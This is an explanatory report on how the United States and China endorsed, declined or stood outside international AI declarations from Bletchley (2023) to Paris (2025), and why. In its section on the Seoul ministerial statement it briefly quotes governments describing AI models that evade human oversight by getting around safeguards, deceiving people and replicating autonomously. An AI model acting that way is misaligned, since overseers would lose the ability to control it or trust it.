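# US and Chinese signatures and refusals on international AI declarations and bilateral AI statements

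## What does it mean when a government endorses or declines an AI declaration?

International declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) are short texts in which governments set out common principles, name risks and promise to work together. The United States and China, home to the most advanced AI industries, have considered many of them since 2023. Both endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. In February 2025 China signed the Paris AI summit declaration, but the United States refused. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

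A count of signatures is not enough to show how worried a government is about AI. Governments endorse texts they have doubts about, refuse texts whose content they could accept, and are absent from some lists because nobody invited them to join. The US signatures suggest that Washington worried about the dangers of AI in 2023, stopped worrying in 2025 and began again in 2026, which may be partly right but would need other evidence to establish.

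### Five forms of endorsement

A government endorses a text by accepting it publicly, in whatever form the occasion offers. Suppose Norway holds a summit on AI in hospitals and publishes a declaration that lists thirty countries as supporters. Newspapers will report that thirty countries "signed" it, although quite possibly no minister signed anything. The Bletchley Declaration has a list of this sort, with 28 countries and the European Union under the words "The countries represented were". A line below the list records that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, so a country missing from a list at publication may still join later.

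The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, usually adopts resolutions by consensus, meaning that a text passes without a vote because no member asks for one. A government can therefore endorse a resolution on AI simply by not objecting. The Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student conferences. A member that doesn't fully agree with a text can let it through and then take the floor to explain what it dislikes. A companion guide, the United Nations' *Action Phase*, notes that a government with "considerable objections" may still join a consensus because most others want the text, even when it would find it difficult to vote yes.

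Co-sponsorship takes more effort. If Kenya drafts a resolution on AI and farming and invites Chile to co-sponsor it, Chile can sign a form at any time until the Assembly adopts the text. An official reads out the late additions just before adoption. The United Nations describes co-sponsorship as "strong support". The co-sponsors' names appear in the verbatim record of the meeting but not in the final published resolution, so someone reading only the resolution cannot tell which states co-sponsored it and which simply did not object.

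A single member can end a consensus by asking for a vote. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes each country's choice, while a show of hands produces only totals. Suppose a recorded vote on a resolution about AI and elections has 150 in favour, 4 against and 12 abstentions, with Brazil voting yes and India abstaining. Brazil has then endorsed the text, and India has declined it in the mildest way available. The call for a vote can also mislead, because governments sometimes force one for reasons that, according to the same guide, have "little or nothing to do with the issue before the conference".

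After a bilateral meeting, the two governments often publish separate readouts instead of a joint text, and these accounts can differ. If one government reports that the leaders "discussed AI safety and chip exports" and the other that they "agreed to cooperate on AI safety", both have endorsed AI safety as a subject, but only the first has put chip exports on the record. The readouts also leave unclear whether the leaders agreed to cooperate on AI safety or only discussed it.

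### Political promises and treaties

Almost none of these texts is a treaty. A treaty creates rights and obligations under international law, and a state that breaks one has acted unlawfully towards the other parties. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. A government that ignores a summit declaration faces embarrassment and lost trust at most.

Lawyers distinguish binding from non-binding texts by what the governments involved intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is still working out the details. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the draft conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted by June. Under them, a non-binding agreement is a written one that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A lawyer first checks whether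 the text states that the participants intend, or do not intend, to create legal obligations. A sentence ruling out such obligations is normally enough to make the text non-binding, unless other clauses contradict it. If the text does not state the participants' intention, the lawyer weighs other elements together, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct. A text's title does not settle the question, and some documents called a "memorandum of understanding" are treaties. A signature does not settle it either. President Gerald Ford and other leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War text on European security, in 1975 without making it a treaty.

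A declaration's wording matters because it helps show whether governments intended to be bound. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to prefer "should", "intend to" or "expect to". It also recommends against "will" because the word causes confusion about what the participants intended. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", often adding "as appropriate", but they never "agree".

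The United Nations says its members spend hours on every word of a draft, and they have reasons to do so even when no court will enforce the text.

A phrase that a government allows in one text can set a precedent for later ones. Many General Assembly resolutions repeat earlier ones with only a few changes from year to year, so that phrase becomes the starting point for the next round. Any government that wants it removed then has to ask and explain why.

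Wording can also spread from one international body to another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019. A month later, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). China belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, so the wording had reached a group that includes China. A non-binding text can also acquire some legal relevance later. According to Fife's summary, members of the drafting committee pointed out that such a text may count as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined.

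Legislators, companies and political opponents at home can also quote a declaration back at the government that accepted it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes an amendment to the Case Act, the US law on reporting international agreements to Congress, that requires the Secretary of State to submit the texts of "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well as binding agreements. A particular AI declaration may or may not fall in that category.

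The preference for consensus leads to more bargaining. One formal objection is enough to block consensus, so each delegation can ask for a change of wording in return for not objecting. But if the others lose patience and call a vote, the government that held out may lose the concessions it had already won.

### Endorsed, declined, outside

A government declines an AI declaration when it could endorse it but does not. If it cannot endorse the declaration because it does not belong to the body concerned or was not invited, it is outside the declaration. In both cases the government is missing from the list of supporters, so its absence alone does not show that it refused.

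| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Endorsed | Outside at adoption; non-members may join |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Outside | Endorsed |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | Endorsed | Outside |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Signed, not ratified | Outside; needs an invitation |

Neither government turned anything down when these bodies adopted their texts. Counting each missing name as a refusal would wrongly give China three refusals and the United States one. It would also make China look more reluctant than the record supports, because several of the early AI texts came from Western groupings.

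The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part. JD Supra's *AI Watch* lists two products of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. G7 leaders welcomed both in October 2023. China is not a G7 member and did not take part in the process.

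The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty, the first of its kind according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States helped draft it, but China did not. A country in China's position cannot join yet, because the Council of Europe (2025) explains that it can invite such a state only after the convention enters into force, and only with the unanimous consent of the parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, and shows that the convention has not entered into force.

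The same register lists a US signature of 5 September 2024 but no US ratification. Signing a treaty of this kind is a step towards legal obligation, and ratification completes it. A summit declaration has no ratification step, so a government's endorsement is complete once it signs.

The OECD principles fit the category of outside least well, because the text invites all other countries to adhere. The OECD (2024) reported that eight non-members had done so by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number of non-member adherents at ten. China did not join the eight, though it presumably could have asked to. This is poor evidence of a refusal, because the invitation has no deadline and a government can leave it unanswered without ever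 making a decision.

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021). China was among them, but the United States was not, because it had formally left UNESCO on 1 January 2019, according to Global Issues' *United States commits to rejoin UN cultural agency* (2023). Euronews' *UNESCO accepts the US back into the fold after a five-year absence* (2023) cites US officials who attributed the country's later return to concern that China was filling the gap, notably in setting standards for AI.

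### What a refusal can mean

Even a genuine refusal can have several causes, most of which reveal little about what a government thinks of AI. Most obviously, the government may reject the text's main message, or it may accept nearly all of the text but object to one clause on regulation, human rights or the environment.

A government may also decline a declaration because it objects to the forum rather than the text. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again at the end of December 2026. *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (UN News, 2025) reports that the US objected to the agency's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member state. None of these reasons concerns AI, so an American absence from a future UNESCO text on AI would not be evidence of American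 views on that text. Once the exit takes effect, such an absence would not count as a refusal either.

A government may decline to sign a declaration because of who is hosting. If it is in a trade dispute with the host, it may not want to hand the host a diplomatic success, whatever the declaration contains. It may also worry about precedent, since officials can find every sentence harmless and still expect the text to become the opening draft for a new agency or binding rules. Finally, it may object to the other supporters. If a rival has gathered them, signing can look like joining the rival's camp.

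The best way to choose among these explanations is to compare what a government accepts in different settings. If it refuses a sentence at one summit and accepts almost the same words elsewhere a few months later, it probably did not object to the wording. Official explanations help, but governments tend to offer the reason that sounds best, and more than one reason may apply. Endorsements deserve the same suspicion, because a government can sign to please the host or to look better than a rival that has refused.

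### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI, a term that comes up repeatedly in disputes over these texts, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley used a somewhat wider definition, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models" and narrower systems with comparable harmful capabilities. The boundary moves as models improve, and a model at the frontier in November 2023 was far behind it three years later.

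Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped someone build, or a loss of human control over AI systems. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The surrounding sentences list intentional misuse and problems of control as the sources of danger, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They give no threshold of deaths or damage, so two governments can accept the word "catastrophic" with quite different events in mind.

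## Why did both governments sign at Bletchley Park, and only the United States at Seoul?

The United States and China could both accept a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park in November 2023 partly because the declaration required so little of them. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers went further and promised to work out how dangerous a model has to be before its risks count as severe. The United States endorsed that text. Chinese officials attended the meeting, but China did not endorse the text, and no public explanation from Beijing is known. The most likely reasons are that the Seoul text was more specific and that it built on a leaders' meeting that the hosts had not invited China to, though the evidence for both is circumstantial.

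### What the governments accepted at Bletchley

The word "catastrophic" began as a British request. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak wanted other governments to adopt the phrase "catastrophic harm". A week later Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, promised to "push hard" for the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks. The governments kept the word in the final text, so the United States and China evidently both found it acceptable, but neither is known to have asked for it.

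The declaration describes loss of control more mildly than Sunak's speech did. Sunak had spoken of "the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", though he placed it among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The phrase could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores instructions to a system that nobody can shut down. The governments also admitted that the capabilities behind these risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that frontier systems would amplify disinformation.

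The 28 countries and the EU made modest promises at Bletchley Park. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international bodies and future summits. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own risk-based policies, including ways to evaluate and test models. They accepted that these policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. No government promised to test or restrict a particular model, or to hand over information about one.

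Each government could also find something it liked in the rest of the text. Washington could welcome the line in favour of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October, two days before the declaration, so the promise to develop national policies required no change in US policy. Beijing could welcome the passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

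### The dispute over inviting China

Sunak had earlier described the summit as open to "like-minded" countries, which left China's place in doubt. In a 17 September editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily objected in advance to China having anything less than a full role.

News of the British invitation came two days later, during a row over the arrest under the Official Secrets Act of a parliamentary researcher, who said he was completely innocent. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech" (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman called it "an authoritarian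 country" and "a significant challenge", and said Britain should engage with it only when doing so served the British public.

The strongest objections came from Sunak's own Conservative Party. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wanted him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing used technology for oppression and regarded AI as "a means of state control", and that "no reasonable person" would expect China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually favoured a harder line on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might learn what others were doing and then go its own way, but thought it would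 be worse to shut China out before talks began.

Truss's point about compliance would have been stronger against a stricter text, because the Bletchley Declaration contains so few definite promises that it would be hard to prove that China, or any other government, had broken it. The objection that a summit might lend Beijing respectability applies whatever the text says, and Sunak's only real answer was that China needed to be there. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Less than a week before the summit, he still could not promise that Chinese officials would attend.

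### What the American and Chinese delegations said

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session of the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States at the leaders' session the next day.

Wu made two demands in the opening session that went beyond safety. According to Coulter, Sandle and James, reporting for Reuters, he said that countries of any size "have equal rights to develop and use AI". He also called for making AI technologies available to the public "on open source terms", meaning that anyone could download, use and adapt them. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, by the state news agency Xinhua, the Chinese delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries in AI governance and promoted the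 Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals that President Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier.

Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought both demands implied criticism of the United States. On 17 October the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, report Drexel's view that the line about equal rights alluded to those restrictions. He also pointed out that China benefits from the open release of AI models, which some in the West were starting to oppose for fear of misuse. Neither demand made it into the declaration, but China signed it anyway. The governments did not affirm an equal right to develop AI, criticise export controls or recommend open-source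 release.

Wu also spoke about safety in terms that Western officials could have used. He called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and insisted that AI should always remain under human control, according to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK.

Observers differed over why China took part. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that attended the summit, interpreted the signature as a sign of appetite in China for international engagement on AI. Several prominent Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had just co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI, and Drexel suspected that they had cleared it with officials first. If so, he thought, the officials might share the academics' worries or see other benefits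 in joining the safety debate, such as gaining time for China to work on its own AI.

### Who could join the testing agreement on the second day

On 2 November a smaller group agreed to a more concrete plan, which the UK government published in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair. Leaders from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models, together with ten companies, none of them Chinese. The tests would cover dangers to national security, public safety and society, before and after a model's release. Governments would share the results with countries where the model would be used, if they could do so safely, and would work with "other governments with aligned interests".

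China did not join the testing agreement, and the reports conflict on whether it had the chance. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that day that the second day's talks had not included Chinese representatives. When a journalist asked why China had not been invited to discuss testing, Sunak replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. A day later, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that, according to Wu's ministry, he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. He was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal and referred questions about the arrangements to the British hosts.

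The two accounts are compatible if Wu attended a different meeting from the one Sunak chaired. Forrest and Devlin had reported beforehand that the second day would involve only like-minded countries, and that Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan would lead separate ministerial talks that day. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said during the summit that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. China was therefore most likely outside the testing agreement. Some doubt remains because the ministry stayed silent when it could have replied that nobody had asked China to join.

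At Bletchley, China was included in the scientific work on AI's risks but not in the plans to test Western companies' models. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), all the countries attending welcomed a British plan for an international scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every country had committed to nominating experts for it.

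### Two groups at the Seoul summit

The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, kept the same two tiers. (Seoul hosted a separate summit on military AI that September, part of the REAIM series.) On the first day, leaders met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI. On the second, ministers met in person and produced the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China's position differed between the two documents, which news reports sometimes confuse.

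Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also endorsed an annex on cooperation between publicly backed AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists the same governments that backed the Bletchley testing agreement, which the leaders cited in their opening paragraph. China endorsed neither text. The organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

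At the AI Seoul Summit, 27 countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the same signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

China's absence from this list appears to have been a refusal. The UK government confirmed that Chinese officials attended and took part in the ministers' discussions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions, and all of them except China adopted the statement. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the statement,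 but they are not on the Japanese list, so they may only have sent nobody senior. No source describes the hosts offering China the text and its officials turning it down, so the refusal is inferred from China's participation.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives signed both ministerial and business statements in Seoul, but it is wrong about the ministerial one. China is not on the official lists of signatories for that statement, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreement.

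| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Probably outside |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Outside |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Declined |

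### How the Seoul ministers went beyond Bletchley

The Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to "severe" risks and never uses the word "catastrophic". That wording sounds weaker, but the statement is far more precise than the Bletchley Declaration about what the risks are and what governments should do about them.

The main addition at Seoul was a plan to set risk thresholds. At Bletchley, governments had agreed that abilities such as guiding a novice through most of the steps of making a nerve agent were worrying, but they had not addressed how much help would be too much. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify the level at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could take a model to that level. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting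 "credible external evaluations" of risky models developed on their territory, and planned to share testing methods through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions".

On weapons, the governments at Bletchley had only named biotechnology as a field of concern. The ministers at Seoul described a specific danger, a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They did not list nuclear weapons among the dangers, but they cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

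The wording changed most on human control. The Bletchley text refers to "unintended issues of control", while the Seoul ministers named a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval, in which a system copies itself and changes its behaviour on its own. "Propensity" covers what a system tends to do as well as what it could do if told to.

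These commitments were still soft. The ministers "plan to" share and collaborate, often "as appropriate", and the text does not oblige any government to block a model that crosses a threshold.

### Why China may have declined

Neither Beijing nor the summit's hosts are known to have given a reason for China not signing at Seoul. The UK government did not mention the missing signature in its release, and said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". The explanations below are therefore inferences, and comparing Seoul with Bletchley helps mainly by making some of them less likely.

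US chip restrictions alone are a poor explanation for China not signing at Seoul, because Washington had tightened them two weeks before Bletchley and China still signed there. Human rights language is also a weak explanation, because the Bletchley Declaration mentions protecting "human rights and fundamental freedoms" too. The Seoul ministers added a reference to international human rights law, but they qualified it with "in accordance with each state's obligations". The passage on weapons should have been easy for Beijing to accept, since China voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and belongs to the chemical and biological weapons treaties that the ministers cited.

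The plans for thresholds and testing are a better explanation for China not signing at Seoul, because they were the largest change from Bletchley. Wu had asked at Bletchley for testing by risk level and for permanent human control, which is evidence against a simple objection in principle. But China may have favoured testing in general without wanting to settle with the United States and its allies what counts as a dangerous capability. Chinese officials may have feared that such thresholds would later become standards for Chinese models, or that joint evaluations would reveal how advanced those models were, though nobody has produced evidence that they had these fears.

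The forum may have mattered as much as the content. At Bletchley the broad group agreed its declaration first, and the smaller group met the following day. In Seoul the smaller group met first. The ministers then opened by "building upon" the priorities that leaders had discussed on day one, so China would have been endorsing the follow-up to a meeting from which the hosts had excluded it. That would have been hard to reconcile with Wu's call at Bletchley for "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefits". But exclusion alone had not stopped China from signing at Bletchley, almost a week after the British press reported the plan to keep Chinese officials out of the second day.

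Another possibility is that the Chinese delegation simply did not get clearance from Beijing in time or lacked the authority to sign. If so, China could perhaps have joined later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration, but there is no sign that it asked to.

The American endorsement is easier to explain, because for the United States the ministers' text mostly extended work already under way. It had taken part in the leaders' session, and at Bletchley it had backed joint testing and announced its own AI safety institute.

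### The Chinese company that made a similar promise

A Chinese company did accept thresholds in Seoul. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, was one of 16 AI companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The companies volunteered to assess their models' risks throughout development and use, set thresholds for unacceptable risks, and explain how they would keep their models within those thresholds. Computer Weekly highlights the most demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a system at all if the company cannot reduce its risks sufficiently. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so before the French summit.

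The commitments required more of Zhipu than the ministerial statement required of any government. Under the commitments, each company could also set its own thresholds, whereas the ministers wanted to develop theirs together. Beijing evidently did not prevent Zhipu from signing, which suggests that Chinese officials could tolerate the idea of risk thresholds. It does not show that they wanted to negotiate thresholds with other governments. A company hoping to win foreign customers also had commercial reasons to join a list that included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

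## Why did China sign the Paris declaration of 2025 and the United States refuse?

China probably signed the Paris declaration because it committed Beijing to very little and included several things Chinese officials had been asking for, such as support for open AI models and help for developing countries. The United States gave no official reason for refusing. Journalists reported that it objected to the wording on inclusion, diversity and the environment, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The two decisions are weak evidence of how much either government fears catastrophic harm from AI, because the declaration barely covers it.

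### What governments accepted in Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French organisers wanted a larger and more optimistic event than the Bletchley Park summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the British had capped attendance at 100, while more than 1,000 people took part in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron also hoped to attract investment, and France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion.

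The main text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six paragraphs and covers only civil uses of AI. A separate Paris declaration dealt with weapons. The statement lists six priorities: wider access to AI, to narrow the digital divide; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet"; and more coordination of international governance.

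Few of these priorities came with a plan. Nine countries, including France, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support public-interest AI projects with data, computing power and training. The governments noted that they had discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact, involving the International Energy Agency, but set no limits on energy use. Other observatories would study AI's effect on jobs.

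On governance, the supporters called for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights law, gender equality and linguistic diversity. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

The Paris declaration has one paragraph on safety, three sentences long. In it, the governments accepted that AI's benefits depend on "Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which roughly means the reliability of what people read and see. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the declaration. The governments did not mention catastrophic harm or problems of control, which they had warned of at Bletchley. They also did not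 mention risk thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They left out the International AI Safety Report too, a scientific study that they had welcomed at Bletchley when it was still a plan and that had come out a week before the Paris summit.

### How many governments signed

The best count of signatories is 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. It comes from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), which includes China and counts the Vatican as a country. The French presidency's press version of 11 February also has 58 numbered lines for countries, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57. It also lists 15 organisations below the countries, ranging from the UN to the AI company Hugging Face.

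Cambodia may have signed late, since Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency expected more countries might join in the hours after the event. News reports gave other totals because they mixed countries with blocs and organisations, or perhaps because they used different versions of the list. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories. The United States and Britain are on neither official list.

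### What Vance said, and what he left out

The United States sent Vice President JD Vance to Paris and refused to endorse the statement, although it could have done so. Vance made four main points in his speech on 11 February, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", and that the administration would make sure AI helped American workers and did not replace them.

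Vance never mentioned the statement. His complaints about regulation concerned two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. The Paris statement endorsed neither law and called for no new ones, though it acknowledged the EU's work on AI along with that of the OECD, the G7 and others. Vance also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI development rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules altogether.

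His remarks on censorship relate more closely to the declaration's text. He objected to European rules on "so-called misinformation", and the only risk the governments singled out in Paris was the one to information integrity. An administration with Vance's views could easily have seen the promise to address that risk as an invitation to censor, but no report identifies the phrase as an American objection.

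Vance also warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He mentioned surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, two well-known Chinese exports, though he did not name China. He was warning against buying such technology and giving adversaries access to AI, and did not say that the United States should avoid signing declarations alongside China.

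### The reported objections

The United States was probably leaning against signing the statement before Vance spoke. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported on 10 February that Biden administration officials had contributed to the draft and that the United States was unlikely to sign it as it stood. Transformer's *Leaked* had already published a draft dated 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office, and predicted trouble over the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability".

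The US reportedly pushed to remove wording of this kind. If so, it failed, because the final text is almost identical to the January draft. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU governments had approved their endorsement by the evening of 6 February. Any large change after that would have required new approval from all 27 governments.

After the summit, CSIS wrote that the United States had "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the problem was the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data inferred the same in Computer Weekly, saying that the administration's version of free speech "blacklists these terms".

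None of this is an official explanation. The Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also reported in *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) that Washington had given none.

| Possible reason for the US refusal | Evidence | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on inclusion, diversity and the environment | Press reports before and after the summit | Inferred; no official confirmed it |
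| Fear of excessive regulation | Vance's speech | Stated as policy; the link to the refusal is inferred |
| Fear of censorship | Vance's speech; the promise on information integrity | Stated as policy; the link is inferred |
| Distrust of authoritarian partners | Vance's speech; China's signature | Stated as policy; the link is inferred |
| Opposition to global governance of AI | CSIS's report on multilateralism; later US statements | Stated later; the link is inferred |

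The explanation that the United States objected to particular words has the most support, because several outlets reported it and Transformer had predicted it from the draft alone. But the outlets may all have relied on a few of the same sources. Vance's speech makes the explanation more likely, since he attacked "ideological bias" in AI and complained that some of America's friends were driving reliable power off their grids.

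Opposition to global governance is another plausible reason for the US refusal, because signing would have reaffirmed support for the two UN projects. A year later, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a "rejection of global governance". But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that US officials had not explicitly taken that position when they declined the Paris statement. They may have held the view privately in February 2025 or adopted it later.

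### Why Britain refused too

Britain also declined to sign, but it gave reasons. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "agreed with much of" the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later, Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

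These reasons fit the declaration's text, which never mentions national security and refers to the UN's plans for AI governance without explaining how they would work. Britain is also unlikely to have had an American-style objection to green language, because it joined agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its emphasis on security was more than an excuse for the press.

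Many observers still suspected that Britain was following the United States. But Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes another spokesperson as saying "this isn't about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, attributes Britain's refusal partly to "strategic alignment with the US" and partly to its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

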